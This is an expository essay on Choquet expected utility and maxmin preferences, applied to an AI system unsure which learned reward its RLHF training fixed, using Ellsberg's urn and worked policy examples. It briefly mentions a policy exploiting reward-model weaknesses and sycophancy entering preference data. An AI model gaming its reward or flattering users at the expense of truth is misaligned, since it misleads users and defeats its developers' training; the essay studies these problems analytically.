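# Choquet Expected Utility, Maxmin Preferences and an AI System's Uncertainty About Its Reward

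## What does it mean for a system not to know its reward?

Choquet expected utility and maxmin expected utility are two theories from economics about how an agent chooses when its evidence does not settle how probable events are. David Schmeidler published the first in 1989, and he and Itzhak Gilboa published the second the same year. In the Choquet theory, the agent weighs events with numbers that need not add up the way probabilities do. In the maxmin theory, it keeps a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set.

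A similar problem arises in machine learning. Developers train many AI systems to increase a reward, a numerical score for how well the system has done. When nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour, developers fit the score to human judgements, and several quite different scores may fit those judgements equally well. The system then cannot tell which score it should increase, and its training may not provide the probability that each is the right one. Whether the two economic theories suit such a system depends on what kind of uncertainty it has.

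### Risk and ambiguity

A roulette player does not know where the ball will land but does know the chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls such a prospect risky, and calls a prospect ambiguous when the probabilities of its outcomes are unknown or only partly known. It also gives the example of global mean surface temperature rising by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone might put the probability at 0.75 but would struggle to explain why it should not be 0.7497.

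Under the dominant theory of the 1950s, an agent treats a guessed probability of one half exactly like a known one. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as though it had a single probability for every event and maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the outcomes.

The best-known challenge came from an analyst at the RAND Corporation. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people neither obey Savage's axioms nor wish to. The most famous of them uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and there are four possible bets on its colour:

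| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer bet I to bet II, and most prefer bet IV to bet III. Bets I and IV are appealing because their chances of winning, 1/3 and 2/3, follow from what everyone knows about the urn. The chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 2/3 for bet II and from 1/3 to 1 for bet III. Preferring bets with known probabilities to comparable bets with unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion.

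Now let r, b and y be the probabilities that an expected utility maximiser gives to red, black and yellow.

- Preferring I to II requires r > b.
- Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r.

No numbers satisfy both lines. This holds for any prize size and any shape of utility function, because every bet has the same two possible outcomes and we need only assume that $100 is better than nothing. Ordinary dislike of risk therefore cannot explain the choices. They violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a state where two options pay the same should not affect the ranking between them. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV, but changing that common payment from nothing to $100 reverses the usual preference.

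Ellsberg thought the pattern was deliberate and orderly rather than a result of confusion, and suggested that people act "as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely" than their best estimates imply. Savage himself made the choices that violate his own axioms when Ellsberg presented them to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another explanation, proposed by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged it, which a model with precise probabilities can accommodate. It also notes that the pattern is common but far from universal, and that some experiments find it less often than textbooks suggest. These findings bear on why people choose as they do, but they don't change the algebra or settle whether a designed system ought to choose the same way.

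An agent can describe the urn without guessing the missing proportion by keeping every distribution compatible with what it knows. In each one, red has probability 1/3, black has some probability b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − b. These distributions form a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents a state of belief. As b rises, the probability of yellow falls by the same amount, so a bet on "black or yellow" carries no ambiguity even though a bet on either colour alone does.

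### How a system gets a reward from comparisons

Uncertainty about a reward arises most plainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned raw language models into usable assistants. In the basic method described by Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions. They collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs as a stand-in for what people want. Then they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. The method is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It matters most where no program can do so, such as in choosing a tone or handling a user who is wrong.

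The raw material is a pile of comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, which is much easier than writing a good answer from scratch. To turn the picks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out as follows. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

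P(rater prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be picked. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73 per cent chance of being picked, and a two-point lead gives it about an 88 per cent chance. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The reward model is often a pretrained language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

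The next step changes the policy, the system's rule for choosing outputs. The developer looks for a policy π whose expected score is high after subtracting a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, usually the model before this step. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and as Liu and colleagues explain, a policy that moves too far may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective".

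### Why the comparisons can leave several rewards open

Some of the ambiguity this procedure leaves about the reward is harmless. The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer doesn't change its predictions. It also doesn't change which policy scores best.

Other slack is more serious. Suppose that whenever raters compared a flattering answer with an unflattering one, the user happened to be right, so the flattering answer was also accurate. A reward for accuracy and a reward for agreeing with the user predict different choices only when the user is mistaken, and if no comparison covers that case, the data fit both. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. Such gaps are hard to avoid because, as Lambert observes, the data are sparse relative to the complexity of what they have to represent. He also lists sycophancy (agreeing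 with or flattering users at the expense of truth) and verbosity among the biases that enter preference data.

Even a comparison that covers the contested case may be hard to interpret, because a rater's choice depends on what they noticed as well as what they value. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of a choice as a default tendency plus the true difference in reward multiplied by the rater's attention. Suppose raters choose a short answer over a careful one 62 per cent of the time, which is log odds of about 0.49. The short answer could really be better by 0.49, if raters gave the difference full attention (a multiplier of 1) and had no default tendency. Or the careful answer could be better by 1, if raters' attention was only 0.2 and they had a default tendency of 0.69 towards short answers, since 0.69 − 0.2 is also 0.49. A million more labels would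 measure the 62 per cent more precisely but would not help decide between these explanations. Xing proves that for any candidate reward and any levels of attention, some set of default tendencies reproduces the observed comparison probabilities exactly. Neither a larger reward model nor a Bayesian prior can extract the missing information from such labels, so it would have to come from further assumptions about how raters behave or from another kind of evidence.

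Raters also differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and one may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The standard model nonetheless assumes that all raters share a single scoring rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when they do not, and the learner cannot see who made which judgement, the fitted score merges their preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it wins on average against the others. The resulting single score does not show that the raters disagreed.

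Training can leave the reward undetermined in a way that matters, and the number of labels is a poor guide to whether it has. How often this happens in real training is an empirical question for later.

### States, policies and payoffs

To bring decision theory to bear, the problem needs a form that decision theory can handle. In that theory a state is one way the world could be, and an option pays some amount in each state. Here the states are the candidate rewards, the reward functions that the training evidence leaves open. The letter θ stands for a candidate reward, with r_θ for its scoring function. The options are policies. The payoff of policy π in state θ is its expected return under that candidate:

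J_θ(π) = the average of r_θ(x, y), over prompts x that users send and answers y that π gives.

Each policy thus becomes a row of numbers, one for each candidate reward θ. Each number involves chance, because prompts vary and a language model's answers are partly random. This chance counts as risk because a developer can estimate the probabilities by counting how often each sort of prompt arrives and sampling as many answers as needed. The only ambiguity is about which θ is right.

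The following example will serve throughout. A system's outputs will face the judgement of one rater, whom a lottery picks from a large pool. One third of the pool reward brevity (θ1), and the system has this figure for certain, because its training data included plenty of comparisons between short answers and long ones. Every other rater rewards either accuracy (θ2) or agreement with the user (θ3). The data never set an accurate answer against an agreeable one, so the system has no information about how this two thirds of the pool divides. It can adopt a blunt policy f, a flattering policy h or a neutral policy g:

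| Policy | Brevity (θ1) | Accuracy (θ2) | Agreement (θ3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f (blunt) | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| h (flattering) | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| g (neutral) | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The numbers are stipulated utilities on a common scale. Real candidate rewards may not share one, which is a difficulty in its own right.

This is Ellsberg's urn with raters in place of balls, where θ1 is red, θ2 is black and θ3 is yellow. Let p, which is between 0 and 2/3, be the probability that the lottery picks a rater who rewards accuracy. As p increases, the mean payoff of f is 1 + 9p and rises from 1 to 7, while that of h is 7 − 9p and falls from 7 to 1. The mean payoff of g is 11/3, or about 3.67, whatever p is.

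An expected utility maximiser needs a value for p. Since nothing distinguishes θ2 from θ3, an even split looks like the natural choice, which sets p at 1/3. Policies f and h then each have a mean of 4, a third of a point more than g.

A cautious designer may hesitate to choose f. If no raters care about accuracy, the mean payoff of f falls to 1, and the system has given up 2.67 points for an advantage that rested on a guess. The system would have used the same p of 1/3 and made the same decision if a survey of ten thousand raters had found an even split as it would with no survey at all. Still, f is not a bad gamble. If the whole two thirds care about accuracy, f beats g by 3.33 points, and a designer who refuses every option with an unknown downside will miss many such gains.

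As with the urn, no single probability p can justify preferring g to both f and h. Preferring g to f requires p to be below 8/27, and preferring g to h requires p to be above 10/27.

If the system can toss a fair coin to choose between f and h, its expected reward is 3 under θ1 and 4.5 under each of the other candidates. This is at least as good as g in every state, so the system has no reason to choose g. The theories disagree on the narrower question of how f compares with g when those are the only two options.

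Their answers depend on how the system represents what it does not know. An ordinary reward model outputs one score and, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, provides no measure of its own uncertainty. They would replace the score with a probability distribution over rewards. This is an improvement, but a single distribution over θ1, θ2 and θ3 still treats the guessed even split the same as the surveyed one. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes learning agents that instead carry a set of prior beliefs and value each choice by its worst case within the set. Another option is a capacity, which gives every event a weight at least as large as that of any event it contains. The weights of θ2 and θ3 need not add up to the weight of "θ2 or θ3". The Choquet integral uses these weights to calculate a value for each policy.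 Should the system rank f above g, and which of these representations should it use?

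## How does Choquet expected utility weigh ambiguous evidence?

The Choquet model began with a problem about two coins. One has a long record of tosses, about half of them heads, and the other has never been tossed. Someone who has to state a probability of heads will probably say one half for both, since nothing favours either side of the new coin. An expected utility maximiser is then indifferent between betting on the two coins. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022) recount in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* that Schmeidler found this hard to accept, because he thought a probability based on too little information deserves less confidence than one based on a long record. Savage himself had written that we feel relatively sure about some probabilities and not about others. Schmeidler was not trying to explain Ellsberg's experiments.

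To remedy this, Schmeidler let the weights of heads and tails add up to less than 1. The weights can stay at 0.5 each for the tested coin. For the untested coin, an agent might give 0.4 each to heads and tails, while "heads or tails" keeps a weight of 1. The agent is sure that the coin will land heads or tails but has no grounds for assigning the missing 0.2 to either.

### Capacities

A capacity ν gives every event a weight. The impossible event gets 0, the whole set of states gets 1, and an event never weighs less than another event inside it. Every probability distribution meets these conditions, but a capacity need not be additive. It is supermodular if, for every pair of events A and B,

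ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B).

When A and B cannot both happen, the inequality means that the weight of "A or B" is at least the sum of the weights of A and B. For the untested coin, heads and tails each have weight 0.4, while "heads or tails" has weight 1, which is more than 0.4 + 0.4. The opposite inequality defines a submodular capacity, and a capacity that is both supermodular and submodular is an ordinary probability.

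In the running example, one third of the raters reward brevity (θ1) and the other two thirds divide in some unknown way between accuracy (θ2) and agreement (θ3). The most cautious capacity gives each event only the share of the pool that the evidence guarantees:

| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| θ1 | 1/3 |
| θ2 | 0 |
| θ3 | 0 |
| θ1 or θ2 | 1/3 |
| θ1 or θ3 | 1/3 |
| θ2 or θ3 | 2/3 |
| θ1, θ2 or θ3 | 1 |

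This capacity is supermodular. For example, if A is "θ1 or θ2" and B is "θ1 or θ3", their union has weight 1 and their overlap, θ1, has weight 1/3. These add up to 4/3, while the weights of A and B add up to only 2/3.

A capacity's weights on single states do not determine its weights on pairs, so the designer has to supply both. With three states, a probability has two free numbers and a capacity has six. With n states, a capacity has 2ⁿ − 2, which is over a million for twenty candidate rewards.

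### From weights to a value

Multiplying each payoff by the weight of its state and adding up the products gives the wrong value for an option when the weights are not additive. Suppose a bet on the untested coin pays 10 on heads and 9.9 on tails. The sum is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 9.9 = 7.96, which is less than a sure 9, even though the bet pays more than 9 however the coin lands.

The Choquet integral avoids this. Number the states so that the payoffs run from worst to best, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. The value of the option is

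V(x) = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)·ν(states 2 to n) + (x₃ − x₂)·ν(states 3 to n) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)·ν(state n).

The calculation starts with the worst payoff, which counts in full because the option pays at least that much in every state. Each increase to the next-highest payoff is then multiplied by the capacity of the set of states that pay at least that higher amount, and the results are added to the worst payoff. The coin bet comes to 9.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 9.94, which is between its two payoffs, as it should be. If the capacity is additive, the result is the ordinary expected value.

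The blunt policy f yields 3, 9 and 0 under θ1, θ2 and θ3, the flattering policy h yields 3, 0 and 9, and the neutral policy g yields 3, 4 and 4.

- For f, the order from worst to best is θ3, θ1, θ2. The value is 0 + 3 × ν(θ1 or θ2) + 6 × ν(θ2) = 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.
- For h, the order is θ2, θ1, θ3. The value is 0 + 3 × ν(θ1 or θ3) + 6 × ν(θ3) = 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.
- For g, the worst state is θ1, and θ2 and θ3 tie above it. The value is 3 + 1 × ν(θ2 or θ3) = 3 + 2/3, or about 3.67.

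The system therefore ranks g above f and h, which no single probability for θ2 could justify. Ambiguity does not lower the value of g, because its payoff rises only once, for accuracy raters and agreement raters together. Six points of f's payoff depend on θ2 alone, which has no weight by itself, so they add nothing to f's value.

A weight of zero is extreme. In *Expected Utility Maximization under Weakened Assumptions Consistent with Behavioral Economics*, Barnett and Ding use a milder capacity for Ellsberg's urn, which assigns 1/6 each to black and yellow, and 1/2 each to "red or black" and "red or yellow". If utility equals money, Ellsberg's four bets are then worth $33.33, $16.67, $50 and $66.67. Bet I is worth more than bet II, and bet IV more than bet III, which matches most people's choices.

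For the raters, the same capacity raises the value of f from 1 to 2.5 and leaves the value of g unchanged. More generally, let θ2 and θ3 each have weight c, and let each of them together with θ1 have weight 1/3 + c. The value of f is then 1 + 9c, which exceeds the value of g only when c is greater than 8/27, or about 0.296. An even split would set c to 1/3, which is only slightly higher, so even mild ambiguity aversion is enough to favor g here. The comparisons that trained the system do not determine c, so someone has to choose it.

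### Mixing two policies

Suppose the system plays f half the time and h half the time. Its payoffs are 3 under θ1 and 4.5 under each of the other candidates. Under the cautious capacity, this mixture is worth 3 + 1.5 × 2/3 = 4, while each policy alone is worth 1. An expected utility maximiser with an even split assigns 4 to f, to h and to the mixture. Mixing removes the whole penalty for ambiguity because f does well under the candidate where h does badly.

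This conflicts with the independence axiom, which is central to expected utility theory. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers one option to another must keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. The system prefers g, worth 3.67, to f, worth 1. When each is mixed half and half with h, the mixture with f is worth 4, as before. The mixture with g pays 3, 2 and 6.5, and is worth 2 + 1 × 1/3 + 3.5 × 0, or 2.33, so the preference reverses. This happens because h makes up for the weakness of f under θ3 but doesn't offset a weakness in g.

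Some mixtures provide no hedge. Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, calls two options comonotonic if no state pays more than another under one option and less under the other. Policies f and h are not comonotonic, since f pays more under θ2 than under θ3 and h pays less. A toned-down version of f that pays 3, 6 and 1 is comonotonic with f because its payoffs have the same order across states. Its value is 1 + 2 × 1/3, or 1.67. An even mixture of the two pays 3, 7.5 and 0.5 and is worth 1.33, halfway between f's value of 1 and the toned-down version's 1.67. A constant payoff is comonotonic with every option, so mixing with one never provides a hedge.

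Mixing options that are not comonotonic can provide a hedge, but it doesn't always. For example, policies f and g rank θ1 and θ3 in opposite orders, yet their even mixture is worth 2.33, only the average of their separate values.

### What Schmeidler assumed and proved

Schmeidler kept independence only where mixing options cannot provide a hedge. Under his axiom of comonotonic independence, an agent that prefers f to g must also prefer a mixture of f with a third option to the same mixture of g with that option, provided all three options are comonotonic with one another. The reversal above doesn't violate this axiom, because h is comonotonic with neither f nor g.

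He worked in a setting that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, where an option yields a lottery with known probabilities in each state. Apart from comonotonic independence, he assumed the following:

- The agent can rank any two options, and its rankings are transitive.
- If one option is at least as good as another in every state, the agent ranks it at least as high.
- No option is infinitely better or worse than another, so small enough changes in a mixture do not overturn a strict preference.
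- The agent is not indifferent between all options.

Schmeidler proved that such an agent behaves as though it had a utility function u for outcomes and a capacity ν for events, and ranked options by the Choquet integral of their utilities. The capacity is unique, and u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Conversely, any agent that ranks options this way meets the conditions.

The running example shows why the capacity alone is enough to value any option. Let ν(E) be the value of a bet that pays 1 if event E happens and 0 otherwise. Policy f is equivalent to three units of a bet on "θ1 or θ2" plus six units of a bet on θ2. The second event lies inside the first, so the two bets never rank a pair of states in opposite orders. This makes them comonotonic. Under the axiom, the values of comonotonic options add up, so the value of f must be 3 × ν(θ1 or θ2) + 6 × ν(θ2). Any other list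 of payoffs breaks into nested bets in the same way, which gives the Choquet formula.

In this proof, the known lotteries give the agent something to mix and fix the scale of u before ambiguity comes in. Gilboa had reached a similar result without them in 1987. He explains that his result is the counterpart of Schmeidler's theorem for an agent given no physical probabilities.

The condition about better options "in every state" also assumes that an outcome is worth the same in all of them. Karni and colleagues retell a case that Aumann put to Savage. A man's wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving, and he can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. He may well bet on her survival, because the money would be worth little to him if she died. The problem is acute for candidate rewards, since a blunt answer that scores highly under one may be worthless under another.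 The running example avoids this problem by treating the payoffs themselves as outcomes, which is legitimate only if the candidates share a scale.

Principi, Wakker and Wang (2024), in *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms*, reversed Schmeidler's restriction by requiring independence only when the options in a mixture vary in opposite directions, as f and h do. They proved that this restricted axiom, with the usual background conditions, brings back expected utility in full, though they had first expected it to lead to Schmeidler's model. Anyone who defends expected utility against Schmeidler therefore has to defend independence for pairs like f and h. The system here is indifferent between f and a sure payoff of 1. Independence would require it to remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with h, but the mixture of f and h is worth 4, and the mixture of the sure payoff with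 h is worth 1. It is hard to see why an agent should ignore that difference if it doesn't know how the raters divide.

### Why a liking for mixtures means supermodularity

A capacity can also describe an agent that likes ambiguity. For example, weights of 0.6 for heads and 0.6 for tails suit an agent that enjoys betting on untested coins. Schmeidler defined ambiguity aversion, which he called uncertainty aversion, as a preference for mixtures: an agent that is indifferent between two options ranks any mixture of them at least as high as either. In his setting, a Choquet agent has this preference exactly when its capacity is supermodular. Epstein (1999) finds Schmeidler's definition less appealing in settings without lotteries.

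Start with an agent that likes mixtures, and take any two events A and B of equal weight. The agent is indifferent between a bet of 1 on A and a bet of 1 on B. An even mixture pays 1 if both events happen, 1/2 if only one does and 0 otherwise. By the Choquet procedure its value is

½·ν(A∪B) + ½·ν(A∩B).

Since the agent likes mixtures, the mixture's value is at least ν(A), which equals ½·ν(A) + ½·ν(B). Doubling both sides gives the supermodular inequality. If ν(A) > ν(B), adding a sure payment of ν(A) − ν(B) to the bet on B makes the agent indifferent between the bets again. Half of the payment then appears on each side of the inequality and cancels.

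The other direction takes a little more work. List the states from best to worst for a given option, and let the weight of each state be the amount by which the capacity grows when that state joins the ones above it. The average of the payoffs with these weights is the Choquet value, because this only rearranges the earlier formula. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For f and h they are:

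| Policy | Weight of θ1 | Weight of θ2 | Weight of θ3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| h | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |

With a supermodular capacity, no ordering of the states gives an option a lower average than ordering them from best payoff to worst. Suppose a list puts state s just before state t although t has the higher payoff, and let S be the set of states listed before both. Swapping s and t changes the weight of t from ν(S∪{s,t}) − ν(S∪{s}) to ν(S∪{t}) − ν(S). Applying the supermodular inequality to S∪{s} and S∪{t} shows that the new weight is no larger than the old one. The combined weight of the two states stays the same, so any weight t loses goes to s, which has the lower payoff, and the average cannot rise. Repeating such swaps puts any list in order from best to worst without ever raising the average.

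The value of an even mixture of two options is the average of its payoffs under the mixture's own weights. In each state, the mixture's payoff is halfway between the payoffs of the two options, so its value is halfway between the two options' averages under those weights. Each of these averages is at least as high as that option's value, because an option's own weights are the least favourable to it. The mixture is therefore worth at least as much as the average of the two options' values. The same argument applies to uneven mixtures.

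The equal mixture of f and h has the same reward under θ2 and θ3, so either row of the table can be used. With the weights of f, policy f averages 1 and policy h averages 7, so the mixture averages 4. When the capacity is supermodular, a Choquet value is the lowest of several ordinary expectations, which links the model to the maxmin rule.

### Aversion in the weights and aversion in the utilities

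In expected utility theory, an agent's dislike of risk appears in the shape of u. If each extra dollar matters less than the one before, u curves downwards, and a sure $50 is worth more than an even chance of $100. A Choquet agent can have a straight u, value every gamble with known odds at its average payoff, and still avoid ambiguous options. Its aversion to ambiguity then comes entirely from the weights, which depend on the option being evaluated. Candidate θ3 has a weight of 2/3 when the system evaluates f, because it is the worst case for f, but a weight of 0 when the system evaluates h, because it is the best case for h. The system learns nothing about the raters between the two evaluations, so the weight changes only because the rank of θ3 does.

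A curved utility can also lead to the choice of g, so it is easy to confuse with ambiguity aversion. Suppose another system assumes an even split between θ2 and θ3 and scores each payoff in the table by its square root. It values f at (√3 + √9 + √0)/3, or about 1.58, and h at the same figure. It values g at (√3 + √4 + √4)/3, or about 1.91, so it also prefers g to both.

A survey of raters would distinguish the Choquet system from the square-root system. If ten thousand raters divide evenly between θ2 and θ3, the Choquet system can give each a weight of 1/3, which raises the value of f to 4, and it then chooses f over g. The square-root system already assumed an even split, so it still chooses g. It would reject the gamble in f even if the odds were known exactly. The systems also differ on a coin toss between f and h. The Choquet system values the toss at 4, while the square-root system values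 it at 1.58, the same as either policy alone, and still chooses g.

A curved utility is the wrong tool for a designer who is worried about missing evidence. It makes the system cautious even about gambles with known odds, and a better survey does not reduce that caution. The designer does need a curved utility if the worry is that a score of 0 would be disastrous even as one possible outcome of a well-understood gamble, because a capacity does not provide caution of that kind.

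In Schmeidler's setting, a mixture is a lottery, which the agent values at the average of the utilities whatever the shape of the utility function u. This keeps the agent's attitude to ambiguity separate from its attitude to risk. The two are harder to separate when options pay money and mixing means averaging the amounts in each state, as in a financial portfolio. Averaging then also smooths the amounts, which appeals to an agent whose u curves downwards. For that case, *Diversification, Convex Preferences and Non-Empty Core* proves that an agent likes mixtures if and only if its capacity is supermodular and its u is concave (never curves upwards).

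Wakker (1990), in *Characterizing Optimism and Pessimism Directly through Comonotonicity*, also describes the pessimism in the weights, but without referring to a general preference for mixtures. Suppose an agent prefers one option to another, and the worse option is comonotonic with a third. Wakker's condition requires the agent to keep that preference when the third option is mixed into both. A pessimist has no reason to switch, because only the better option may gain from a hedge. The earlier reversal between g and f is compatible with this condition because f, the worse of the two, was not comonotonic with h.

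### Does a coin toss really remove the ambiguity?

In 1961, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa used hedging to argue against ambiguity aversion. Someone betting on an urn with unknown numbers of red and black balls can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. Whatever colour comes out, the chance of winning is one half, just as for an urn with fifty balls of each colour. Raiffa concluded that nobody has a reason to pay extra for the known urn.

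Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, replies that Raiffa's argument assumes one way of evaluating the coin toss. Raiffa fixes the colour of the ball and averages over the coin. An agent may just as well fix the side on which the coin lands, which leaves it with an ambiguous bet either way, and average the values of the two bets. This is more natural if the ball is drawn after the toss. In Saito's model, a number δ between 0 and 1 represents how far the agent believes that randomising removes the effects of uncertainty. He uses maxmin values, but in the running example these can be the same as the Choquet values above. A fair coin toss between f and h is then worth 4δ + 1(1 − δ), or 1 + 3δ, and the agent prefers it to g only if δ is above 8/9.

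Saito also points out that Ellsberg's subjects could not choose both the urn and the colour, and that randomising requires an agent to stick to the result. That commitment looks difficult in the running example. Once the coin has selected f, the system holds a policy it values at 1 while g, which it values at 3.67, is still available. A system that reconsidered at that point would abandon f for g, and it would also abandon h if the coin had selected h.

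In the Anscombe–Aumann setting, the state resolves before the randomising device does, as Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) note in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*. This order makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser, but it rules out some plausible patterns of ambiguity aversion. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, studied experiments in which subjects make several choices and the experimenter carries out one at random, which could serve as a hedge. About half of the ambiguity-averse subjects appeared to treat their choices as one combined problem, and the other half took each choice separately.

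The value of hedging in a deployed policy depends largely on how often the policy randomises. If a system answers thousands of prompts for the same rater and is blunt in a random half of them, its average score will be close to 4.5 whether the rater rewards accuracy or agreement. The hedge then secures that average however one evaluates a single toss. If the system tosses a coin once before deployment and keeps to the result, either rater will score it at 9 or at 0, and the value of the hedge again depends on δ.

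## When do the Choquet and maxmin rules agree, and what can a supermodular capacity not express?

The maxmin rule values each policy at its lowest expected payoff over a set of distributions, so it needs no capacity. In the running example, the set contains every distribution (1/3, p, 2/3 − p) over brevity (θ1), accuracy (θ2) and agreement (θ3), with p between 0 and 2/3. The blunt policy f has its lowest expected payoff, 1, at p = 0, and the flattering policy h has the same minimum at p = 2/3. The neutral policy g has an expected payoff of 11/3 for every p.

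The Choquet integral gave the same values under the cautious capacity. A theorem explains the match, but only for some sets of distributions. A set of distributions can represent some ordinary knowledge about raters that a supermodular capacity cannot.

### Maxmin expected utility and its axioms

Statisticians used worst-case rules before economists did. Abraham Wald wrote in 1950 that a minimax solution seems reasonable when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that a journal published in 1989, derived such a rule from conditions on an agent's preferences. They worked in the same setting of states and lotteries that Schmeidler used for the Choquet model. Their agent ranks options by

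V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected value of u(f) under P,

where u is a utility function and C is a credal set. The smallest expected value over a credal set is called the lower expectation.

Four of the six maxmin axioms are also the background conditions of Schmeidler's theorem. The fifth is uncertainty aversion, a preference for mixtures that all maxmin agents have but not every Choquet agent shares.

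The sixth axiom, certainty independence, is new. An agent that prefers f to g must still prefer f after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same constant option, which cannot provide a hedge. Gilboa and Schmeidler found this easier to accept than full independence because a person can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than one with an arbitrary option.

Comonotonic independence implies certainty independence. Suppose an agent obeys comonotonic independence and prefers f to g, which need not be comonotonic with each other. Let x and y be the sure payoffs that the agent ranks equal to f and g, respectively. Constants are comonotonic with everything, so a mixture of f with a constant ranks equal to the same mixture of x with that constant, and likewise for g and y. Since the agent prefers x to y, it prefers the mixture with x to the mixture with y, and therefore the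 mixture with f to the mixture with g. The converse does not hold, as an example with four candidate rewards will show.

The credal set C follows from the axioms. Under certainty independence, adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the value, and doubling every payoff doubles the value. Uncertainty aversion makes the value of an even mixture of two options at least the average of their separate values. The value is therefore a concave function of the payoffs, so for each option there is a linear function that equals the value at that option and is never below it elsewhere. The remaining properties force each of these linear functions to be an expectation under some probability distribution. C is the set of these distributions, and the value of an option is its lowest expectation over C. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that the agent's preferences determine C uniquely.

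The two independence axioms play the same roles in newer models. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) describes agents that combine a pessimistic and an optimistic evaluation of each option. Replacing the model's certainty independence axiom with comonotonic independence and dropping a convexity condition turns both evaluations into Choquet integrals.

### Why a supermodular capacity gives the minimum over its core

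The core of a capacity ν is the set of probability distributions P with P(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. The name comes from cooperative game theory, where ν(A) is the amount a coalition A can earn by itself. There, the core is the set of ways to share the total that give every coalition at least what it could earn alone.

For the cautious capacity, a distribution in the core must give θ1 at least 1/3 and "θ2 or θ3" at least 2/3. The two probabilities add up to 1, and so do the two minimums, so each probability must equal its minimum. The other weights add no restriction. The core is therefore the set of distributions (1/3, p, 2/3 − p), which is the same set that the maxmin rule used.

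If ν is supermodular, the Choquet value of every option equals its lowest expected value over the core. The proof has two steps.

**The Choquet value never exceeds the expectation under a core distribution.** Replacing the capacities in the Choquet formula with the probabilities of a core distribution P gives the ordinary expected value under P. Each increase in payoff then has a multiplier at least as large as before. This step does not use supermodularity.

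**Some core distribution attains the Choquet value.** List the states from best payoff to worst as t₁, …, tₙ, and let Sₖ be the set of the first k. Give state tₖ the probability ν(Sₖ) − ν(Sₖ₋₁). The previous section used these weights and showed that the average payoff under them is the Choquet value. They still have to lie in the core. Take any event E and any tₖ in it, and apply the supermodular inequality to the events Sₖ₋₁ and E∩Sₖ. Their union is Sₖ and their overlap is E∩Sₖ₋₁, so

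ν(Sₖ) − ν(Sₖ₋₁) ≥ ν(E∩Sₖ) − ν(E∩Sₖ₋₁).

Adding these inequalities over all the states in E gives the probability of E on the left. On the right, each term cancels part of the next, leaving only ν(E). So the probability of E is at least ν(E), as the core requires.

In the running example, ranking the states by f gives the order θ2, θ1, θ3, so their probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. This is the core distribution with p = 0, while the same procedure for h gives the one with p = 2/3. The milder capacity of Barnett and Ding, which gives θ2 and θ3 a weight of 1/6 each, has a core in which p runs from 1/6 to 1/2. The lowest mean of f is then 1 + 9/6 = 2.5, which matches the Choquet calculation. A designer who picks a weight c for θ2 and θ3 in effect lets p range from c to 2/3 − c.

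Gilboa and Schmeidler credit the theorem to Schmeidler's *Integral representation without additivity* (1986). The theorem builds on the fact that a supermodular capacity gives each event the lowest probability that any measure in the core assigns it. According to *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023), this fact is usually credited to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) applies the theorem separately at each level of value, for agents whose capacity changes with how valuable the option is.

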